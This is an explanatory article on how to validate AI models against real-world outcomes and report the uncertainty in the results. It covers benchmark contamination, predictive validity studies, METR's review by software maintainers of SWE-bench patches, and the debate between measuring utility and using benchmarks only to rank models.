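# Testing AI models against real-world outcomes and reporting the uncertainty of the results

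## What does it mean to validate an AI model against real-world outcomes?

Validating an AI model against real-world outcomes means checking whether people get the results they want when they use it. For example, a study might check whether the code a model writes goes into a product and keeps working, whether patients get better, or whether the events it forecast happen. An outcome is something that happens in the world after someone uses a model and that people care about for its own sake. Most published evaluations instead run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the share it solved.

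Benchmarks became the normal way to judge AI because they cost little, anyone can repeat them, and they test every model on the same tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Researchers received a narrow problem and public data, and DARPA then tested their systems on data they had not seen. The scores measured how well a system handled that narrow problem, but people now use benchmark scores to support much broader claims, such as that a language model has some general ability or that one product is the better buy.

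SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem that someone fixed in an open-source software project. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on the result. Suppose a coding assistant scores 80%, and a company is deciding whether to give it to its engineers.

### From "scored 80%" to "will help here"

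The company has to make four inferences, and each needs its own support. The first is from 500 tasks to all tasks of that sort, the second is from tasks of that sort to the work its engineers do, the third is from the patches the assistant writes to what the engineers do with them, and the fourth is from what the engineers do with the patches to better or cheaper software.

Statisticians best understand the step from the sampled tasks to all similar tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization and give three conditions that together suffice for it: the model must be independent of the test data, the test items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. It is still easy to confuse accuracy on the sample with accuracy on the population, a problem that the US standards institute NIST addresses in a guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox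 with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence leaves open whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

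The independence condition fails when test tasks or their solutions are in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated in this way. An assistant trained on some of the answers may score 80% on the benchmark's 500 tasks and much less on new ones.

It is harder to infer from a benchmark score how well a model will do real work. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can grade. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these tasks as "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not". The grader can also be wrong. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as the replacement, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.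 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tests rejected correct patches because they required details the task never mentioned, while others passed incomplete patches because they checked too little. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct a score.

The amount of evidence needed to validate a model depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook takes little further evidence, but concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert takes much more. Similarly, the company needs much more evidence to claim that "this assistant can do an engineer's job"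 than to claim that "this assistant fixes small bugs in well-tested Python libraries".

Real-world outcomes also depend on how people use a model's output. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the output may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft decision that a person confirms or revises. An engineer may accept a bad patch or spend an hour rewriting a good one, and a benchmark score does not measure either. There is some evidence that these habits matter. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects after the projects had accepted it. For every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged (accepted into its main code) without review, the maintenance burden of its AI-written code was about 6% higher. This association across projects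 is consistent with the benefit of an assistant depending partly on who checks its work, though careless projects may differ in other ways too.

The last step, from use to outcome, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. Without the AI tool, people would usually rely on something else. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who build and fund AI tools in poorer countries, lists a static chatbot, a human teacher and a paper-based process as possible comparisons. For the company, the realistic alternative is probably last year's coding assistant, so a product that looks excellent compared with no help may still add nothing to what the engineers already have.

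Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. Effort is therefore best spent on the weakest inference. Doubling the number of benchmark tasks strengthens the generalization inference, but it doesn't help a company whose main doubt is whether its engineers will read the patches. Even if every inference holds, the decision to adopt a tool depends on further conditions, including that the decision rule reflects what the users value, treats different groups fairly and has no harmful side effects on the wider system.

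### Proxies, estimands and validity

A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of an outcome. Passing tests is a proxy for working software, and a reviewer's approval is a somewhat closer one. Evaluators cannot avoid proxies, because an outcome may take a year to arrive and be expensive to measure. Problems arise when evaluators use a proxy result to make a claim about the outcome and no one has checked that the two are correlated.

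An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation tries to estimate, including the population, the conditions of use and the comparison. Specifying it reveals differences that a single percentage hides. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, shows that one set of results can be used to estimate several such quantities. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks from project A and 20 from project B, and an assistant solves 90% of the tasks from A and 40% of those from B. It solves 80 of the 100 tasks (72 from A and 8 from B), so its score is 80%. If the two projects count equally, its score is the average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%. Both scores are correct, but they describe different mixtures of work, and a company whose code resembles project B should expect something nearer 40%.

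The system being tested must be specified just as carefully. Huang notes that a leaderboard entry for an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) describes the base model together with its prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. A company that buys the same base model and runs it with different software is using a system that the benchmark did not test.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues use "construct" for an abstract quality that no one can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning, and "criterion" for something observable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A coding test that rewards guessing an unstated function name has a construct validity problem, because guessing names isn't part of programming ability. Criterion validity is how well a test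 score agrees with an external result that matters. Researchers call this predictive validity when the result comes later; for AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Checking a coding benchmark's predictive validity would require scores for many coding assistants and a measured result from real projects for each one.

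A test might measure pure problem-solving accurately and still predict little about an assistant's value in a messy codebase. Another might predict that value well for reasons its designers never understood. On the view that Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt, validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark itself valid or invalid. The olympiad score, for example, supports the linear algebra claim rather well but the expert reasoning claim poorly.

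### One coding assistant, four answers

The question "Does the coding assistant work?" can refer to at least four quantities: the share of tasks on which its patches pass the tests, the share on which the project's maintainers would accept them, the hours it saves a developer, and the number of defects that surface within a year. The available studies show that the answers can differ, but they covered different tools in different periods, so their figures do not describe a single product.

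METR asked active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. In early 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although the leading models of that period could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. Xia and Miller found that developers changed or removed AI-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates over about a year, but that the AI-written lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals).

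A coding assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A patch can pass every test but be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. A patch that a maintainer would accept can still take longer to request, read and check than to write by hand. Code that saved an hour in June may need three hours of extra work in December. All four measures also depend on the model and on how people use it, so a newer assistant could improve on one without changing another. A company that mostly writes throwaway prototypes should care about hours saved and very little about defects a year later, while a bank probably has the opposite priorities.

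### The kinds of outcome evidence

The four main kinds of evidence about outcomes, ordered roughly from least to most direct, are expert acceptance of the output, events whose results become known later, observation of the model in use, and randomized trials. The order is rough because, for a forecaster, the predicted event may itself be the outcome that matters.

Expert acceptance means that qualified people judge the model's work by the standard they apply to real work. This takes many hours of skilled labor. METR paid four maintainers from three projects by the hour to review 296 AI-written patches. Such review can catch faults that an automated grader misses and establish that a competent person would accept the work, but it cannot establish that the work will hold up afterwards. Experts also disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. METR mixed in human-written patches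 that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An acceptance rate for AI work is hard to interpret without a human baseline like this one, since 60% would mean something quite different against a baseline of 68% than against one of 100%.

For some questions, researchers can check a model's predictions against what actually happened. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers submitted 160 models that used earlier interviews with more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their households had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored the predictions against a wave of the survey that was not yet public, so nobody could have fitted a model to the answers. All the models did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better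 than guessing the average, the best score for material hardship was 0.23.

This kind of evidence mostly requires waiting, and it suits only models that make predictions. It can show how accurately a model predicts real events, on questions whose answers could not have leaked. Whether anyone benefits from acting on the predictions is a separate question, since a school might know exactly which pupils will struggle and have no useful help to offer them.

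Observation in use means tracking what happens after people adopt a model. This is easy with software, because projects keep a public record of every change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected about 302,600 code changes that carried an explicit trace of an AI tool and ran automated checkers on the code before and after each one. No panel of reviewers could read that much code. Of the trackable problems that the AI changes introduced, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. But most of those problems were "code smells", weaknesses of style or structure that may never hurt anyone, so even data from real use can consist of proxies. The method also misses AI-written code that left no trace in the record.

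A more fundamental limit is that outcomes observed in ordinary use may not show what the AI caused, because people choose when to use it. They may give it easy tasks or, when rushed, code that nobody wants to work on. Either habit produces a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases observed differ from the cases of interest. Comparing AI-written with human-written code then mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the choice. Hospitals and other places where a mistake could do harm can use a more cautious form of real-world testing, the shadowing study, in which staff can see and assess the model's output but do not act on it. This shows how the model performs on real cases at little risk, but not what would change if staff relied on it.

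A randomized trial removes the selection problem by assigning the AI to people or tasks at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so the difference in their results estimates the uplift, which is the change in people's results caused by access to the model. Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe one such trial in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, some students received feedback on their essays from an AI platform called Letrus. They wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than students without it. The state then extended the platform to all its schools, a decision the trial supported much better than a count of satisfied users could have.

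Trials are slow and expensive, so Abrol and colleagues advise funders against demanding them too early. The developer may well have replaced the model by the time results arrive. The Center for Global Development's minimum for testing a model's output is 30 to 50 example interactions with expert review. Its minimum for measuring impact includes a comparison group, a sample large enough to detect the effect, and a frozen or closely tracked version of the product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists problems that can arise during trials, including control groups that use AI anyway, participants who share it with one another, and models that change partway through. The paper treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration, with particular users and tasks, and advises against generalizing from it to AI as a whole.

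Randomization makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't ensure that the researchers measured an outcome that matters. For example, a flawless trial could give strong evidence that programmers produce more lines of code with AI without showing that they produce better software.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Each of these methods produces an estimate from a limited number of cases. Suppose the coding assistant attempts 100 tasks and solves 80. With a different 100 tasks from the same pool, it might have solved 77 or 85. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling, and here it is about 4 percentage points. A confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range of 72% to 88%. This is called a 95% confidence interval because, if evaluators repeated the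 test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so with 400 tasks and the same 80% score it would be 2 points.

Small leads on a leaderboard often disappear under this treatment. Huang compared two leading SWE-bench entries with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 were too close to call under a rule that counted a difference only if its interval excluded zero and the gap was at least 2 points. Larger differences hold up. METR estimated an average gap of 24.2 points between the automated grader and the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7, after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human patches. Chance in which patches they reviewed cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. However, the maintainers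 came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the standard error does not account for how maintainers of the other nine might have judged.

The evaluator's uncertainty about the model is different from the model's uncertainty about its own answers, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant states 99% confidence in each of its 100 patches, and 80 of them work. The assistant is overconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, because calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which events occur. The evaluator's standard error for the success rate is about 4 percentage points, whatever confidence the assistant stated. Testing on thousands more tasks would make that standard error much smaller but would not make the assistant any less overconfident. Conversely, an assistant's stated confidence can match its success rate perfectly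 while an evaluator who has seen it attempt only ten tasks is still very unsure what that rate is.

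## Do benchmark scores predict performance outside the benchmark?

A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others, but the correlation is often too weak to identify the best model for a particular job. Researchers have hardly ever checked scores against real-world outcomes. Among people who accept both points, some want to evaluate models by what happens to the people who use them, while others think benchmarks remain useful for ranking models.

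### How researchers test predictive validity

Each model counts as one data point. Researchers run a set of models on the benchmark and on something it ought to predict, called the criterion, and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, the formula is

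ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two positions. Suppose a benchmark ranks five coding assistants A, B, C, D, E, and a company's engineers try all five and rank them B, A, C, E, D. Four assistants have moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That is a high correlation, but the engineers still prefer a different assistant from the one at the top of the benchmark.

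A high correlation can also come from general ability. Stronger models do better at almost everything, so a chemistry test might predict skill at legal drafting without measuring anything about law. Partial correlation is meant to remove this effect. Researchers predict each model's rank on the benchmark, and its rank on the criterion, from its size and its scores on unrelated tests. They then correlate the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. If models that rank higher than predicted on the benchmark also tend to rank higher than predicted on the criterion, the benchmark adds some information beyond what size and the unrelated tests provide.

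The most practical check is to predict withheld results. Researchers can withhold a whole benchmark and predict its scores from the other benchmarks, or withhold a whole family of models and predict its results from other families. Withholding single models would make the task too easy, because models from one developer often share training data and design. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

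### Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used all of these methods except the withheld benchmark. They tested 23 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from six families on four benchmarks of commonsense reasoning. In WinoGrande, for example, the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag it must choose the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also used a revised version of each benchmark, in which researchers had filtered or paraphrased the questions to remove known faults. They compared the scores with performance on eight tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, spotting sarcasm, or recognising a remark as a request.

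Benchmark scores predicted performance on only a few of these tasks. They correlated most clearly with scores on False Beliefs (the task about mistaken characters) and TRIP (which involves tracking physical events through a story). Some correlations with the task on implied meanings were negative, so models that did better on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task. A model's benchmark rank differed from its task rank by six places on average, and typically only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

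Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and three tests of other abilities, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, this is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing. Benchmark scores looked more useful for predicting the results of a withheld model family, at least on the two best-predicted tasks. Adding commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy from about −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several combinations of benchmarks. For sarcasm, every prediction was worse than guessing the average, although benchmark scores had correlated with sarcasm accuracy across the full set of models.

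Repairing the benchmarks didn't make their scores more predictive. Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. WinoWhat, a paraphrase of WinoGrande, changed the ranking, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Cleaner questions are worth having for other reasons, but benchmark designers can't assume that they improve prediction.

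Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the benchmarks predicted False Beliefs and TRIP best because these tasks resemble the benchmarks, since both ask a model to pick the option that fits a described situation. If so, even the successes may show only that a test predicts similar tests. Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. One of the tasks that the benchmarks failed to predict has only 31 questions, so the score of a model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With that much noise in the scores, no benchmark could predict the ranking of the models very well.

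### One general factor and what it misses

Companies choosing a model are more likely to look at economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether these measure anything that ordinary tests miss. It used the scores shown on 6 July 2026 on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers under one procedure. After a rule for missing scores was applied, the data covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

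Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all the others, one factor can summarise most of the scores. When Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the benchmarks share. The exact percentage depends on the number of factors fitted, because a single factor would account for 100% by definition.

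To decide how many factors the data justified, Zhu compared the table with random tables of the same shape. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The strongest pattern in the real data accounted for 9.53 units, far above the cutoff of 1.79 from the random tables. The second accounted for 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57. By this rule there was one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. The number of factors depends a good deal on the rule, and Zhu notes that earlier researchers found three among 29 models and eight among 60.

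His predictive test, by contrast, showed that the table contains useful information that a single index loses. He withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, the three-factor summary reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

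The two tests disagree because the structural test detects a second pattern only if it is strong enough to stand out from chance in a table of 96 rows, while the predictive test can detect a gain of a few hundredths. That gain appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, although those predicted less accurately overall. The three-factor summary also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specifically economic. Each withheld economic benchmark still had the other three among its predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

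He also found that release date explained about half the variance in the main factor (R² of 0.505), which may matter more to a buyer. A leaderboard that mixes old and new models therefore largely shows that newer models are better. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem. Removing the date trend lowered the main factor's share to 59.6%, but the interval for that drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain. Evidence of this kind also goes out of date quickly. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed three of the four economic benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench) as legacy evaluations.

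### Benchmarks with the same label

If two benchmarks are both meant to measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a test of something else. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked 56 benchmarks for both properties, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and dropped eight that either barely separated the models or had results that depended heavily on answer format.

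Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed with one another, but those with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label. A buyer therefore can't conclude much when a model leads on "reasoning" and trails slightly on "knowledge". Benchmarks of safety concepts often didn't agree even when they shared a label. They may still be well built, since a label such as "refusing dangerous requests" may cover several different skills.

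Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what their label said. BBQ is a test of social bias that describes a situation and asks a question the text may not answer, such as which of two people at a gym is strong. When the text doesn't answer it, the correct response is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model will get this wrong, but so will one that reasons poorly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A better score may therefore reflect better reasoning with no change in bias, yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model.

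The scoring method also mattered. The researchers divided the benchmarks into those graded by an automated judge (a language model that marks another model's answers) and all the others. Whether two benchmarks were in the same group predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a concept. Gevers and Daelemans scored every benchmark and task in the same way, by the probability the model gave to each option, so part of any correlation they found in their common sense results may come from the shared method. Changing the method can also change how models rank on identical questions. On four format-sensitive benchmarks, the rankings that Desai and colleagues obtained had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from an earlier project that prompted the models differently.

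### Other tests as the criterion

All three studies compare tests with other tests. A task about mistaken characters is closer to real conversation than HellaSwag is, and an economic benchmark is closer to a job than an exam is, but neither measures an outcome such as a finished project or a satisfied customer. Zhu puts external economic impact outside his study's scope. Such comparisons can show that a benchmark fails to predict even a similar test, but a benchmark that does predict one may still not predict performance in real work. Zhu cites an audit of 445 benchmarks, which found that only about half came with any evidence of construct validity. METR's review of coding patches is a rare comparison with something closer to real use, but it covers one benchmark and a handful of models.

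The samples are also small. If 23 independent models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.75. But models in the same family are not independent. In the extreme case, where each of six families counted as one data point, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. Adding more sizes of the same model does little to narrow the interval. Desai and colleagues allowed for this dependence by resampling whole families when they calculated confidence intervals for correlations.

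Testing a wide range of models can also make a benchmark look more useful than it is. Gevers and Daelemans tested models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. A correlation across the whole range can therefore be high even when the order of the top models is close to random. A company choosing among three leading products needs a benchmark that can distinguish nearly equal models.

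### The case for measuring utility

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, think that evaluators should measure what happens to the people who use a system, and that better benchmarks will not solve the problem. They collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well by some metric and then disappointed, and sorted the causes into three kinds of failure.

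Proxy displacement means treating an easy metric as if it were the thing people want. In one experiment, about 40% of the code completions from GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security weakness, which a count of passed tests does not measure. Temporal collapse means mistaking short-term or assisted performance for a lasting gain. Some mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms within two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak. Distributional concealment means that a good average hides harm to some group. One widely used health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and at the same risk score Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

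Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as a change in what a person is able to do:

U = C(after) − C(before).

C is a list of measurements, such as decision quality, retention and safety, for a given person, goal, setting and time. They keep it as a list because in a single total, a gain on one measurement could hide a loss on another. Their invented example is a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that 89% of the assistant's solutions pass their tests and that engineers close tickets 32% faster. The imagined utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, who lose some of their unassisted skill, and −0.5 for security review. These figures show what a report could look like and are not evidence about any real assistant.

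The baseline can be a person's ability before they ever used the system, or their ability without it at the same later date. The choice matters a great deal because the earlier baseline mixes the assistant's effect with everything else that happened in between. A junior engineer, for example, learns a lot in her first year with or without AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj's procedure includes comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which separates these effects if the groups are otherwise alike.

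The 28 cases cannot show how often good scores mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe each as a system that scored well and then failed, and they do not explain how they searched for them. (They also give the number as 25 and 24 in other places.) If 1,000 high-scoring systems had gone into use, a search for failures could turn up the same 28 whether 30 of the systems had failed or 900. Testing whether scores are informative would require comparing the failure rates of high-scoring and low-scoring systems, but this collection has no successes and no low scorers. Several cases also concern older technology, such as hospital alarms and a criminal-sentencing score, and in the one on AI summaries, probable harm is inferred from research on memory, without observing any students who used them.

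Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient" for utility where the consequences are serious. Their cases do support "not sufficient", since that takes only one sound counterexample. But they offer no evidence that low-scoring systems don't help people, which they would need to support "necessary". The three failures are also a sensible checklist for anyone planning a study, however common they turn out to be.

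The obvious objection to measuring utility for every system is the cost. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the harm from failed deployments costs far more than the evaluations would, but that depends on how often deployments fail, which their cases can't show. They also suggest cheaper tools, including simulated users and quick metrics for particular kinds of user, both calibrated against data from real deployments. This seems right, but it means their framework needs predictive validity as much as a benchmark does. Someone would still have to show, for example, that a quick metric for junior engineers predicts how useful a system is to them in practice.

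### Benchmarks as instruments for ranking

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks for a more limited purpose. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the familiar complaints, including that researchers tune models to the test and that results often don't carry over to the real world. He accepts them all in an essay of the same title that introduces the book. He wants to explain why the field progressed anyway. Machine learning researchers put test data on the internet and competed over it for years, against statisticians' advice to keep it locked away.

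Research on image recognition suggests that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated the field in the 2010s. *Compass and certificate* (Koyejo) describes an experiment in which researchers built a new ImageNet test by closely following the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. The main model designs of the ImageNet years ranked identically on both datasets.

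Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each design on the new data, so they showed that a design that does better on one dataset usually does better on another. This is useful to researchers, who, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, justify new methods largely by beating the best earlier score. It is less useful to a company buying a language model, which gets a finished product and seldom retrains it. The pattern also has exceptions. When researchers tried ImageNet-era designs on six practical image collections, including photographs of diseased leaves and possible skin cancers, later designs brought little or no improvement on four of them.

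Hardt thinks rankings are less dependable for language models. Developers train them on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have been trained much more on the tested task than another. He compares them to students who have prepared differently for an exam, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. This would compare the underlying models more fairly, but someone who will use a model as sold may prefer to know how it performs without the extra training.

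Combining many tasks into one ranking, which Hardt compares to an election, creates another difficulty. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models by their average position over three tasks, and model X beats model Y on two of them. X leads with an average of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. If two weak models are added that finish below both on those two tasks but between Y and X on the third, X drops to fourth place on the third task and its average becomes 2. Y's average is still 1.67, so Y now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view as benchmarks being fundamentally broken but fixable.

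### When a ranking is enough

Hardt's position conflicts less with Mondal and Bhardwaj's than it seems to, because the two positions concern different decisions. Koyejo compares one use of a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and the other to a certificate, which has to justify trust.

A ranking is enough when someone must pick one of the ranked options and they cost about the same, as when a research team chooses between two training methods or a company has already decided to buy one of two coding assistants. Suppose the assistants score 80% and 70% on a benchmark but solve only 30% and 25% of the tasks in the company's own code. The benchmark greatly overstated how well both would perform, but the company would still choose the better product by following the ranking. This works only if the order holds for the company's kind of work, and the shifts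 of six places that Gevers and Daelemans found are a reason to check.

An assistant's success rate matters, as well as its rank, when a decision involves comparing it with something outside the ranking. A company deciding whether to buy any assistant has to compare it with how its engineers work now, and at a 30% success rate the time spent checking bad patches might outweigh the benefit. If the better of two assistants costs twice as much, the company needs to know how much better it is. A decision to accept patches without review depends almost entirely on the failure rate and on how much harm each failure does.

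Koyejo points out that a development team misled by a benchmark usually wastes one of its own training runs, whereas wrongly judging a system ready for use can harm people who had no say in the decision. A company that distrusts a score can run a pilot before committing to a system. A regulator often can't, and developers will train their models to pass whatever threshold it sets. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the level of performance that holds up under such training, and Koyejo thinks nobody has yet worked out how to provide it for general-purpose systems.

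## Would the people who need the work accept it?

Acceptance depends heavily on the work and on how researchers ask the question. In late 2025, the same model matched or beat professionals on most tasks in one test of paid work and failed about 97% of the projects in another. In both tests, experts stood in for the client. METR's March 2026 study of coding patches is the most useful starting point because it compares judgments like these with benchmark scores for the same patches.

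### METR's maintainer study

METR had four software maintainers review patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and, as a side check, 31 that had failed.

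The review took place on GitHub, where these projects normally review code. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model and which were the 47 written by humans. Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

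The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. The acceptance rate is lower because most of the rejected patches were near misses, which still count as rejections.

### Adjusting for the human baseline

Even a model whose patches were exactly as good as the human ones would have only about 68% of them accepted. METR corrected for this by dividing each acceptance rate by the human one:

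adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68.

If 34% of a model's patches are accepted, its adjusted rate is 50%, and the adjusted rate for the human patches is 100%. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass its tests.

Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate across the five models (standard error 2.2). The adjustment reduces the gap to 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. Noise among reviewers may therefore explain about 11 points of the raw gap, but not the rest.

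The 68% baseline is an estimate from 47 patches, with a standard error of about 7 points, but METR treats it as exact when calculating the standard error of the gap. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. It would disappear only if maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches were about 39%, which is very hard to reconcile with the 68% they accepted.

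Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, because these were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and lowered the models' adjusted rates.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In the side check of 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, but even then about half of the 24-point gap would remain.

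### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

The maintainers rejected patches because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were badly written, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

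METR also tested whether the gap arose because maintainers rejected patches over small flaws, which may take only ten minutes to fix. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half their scores from the automated grader.

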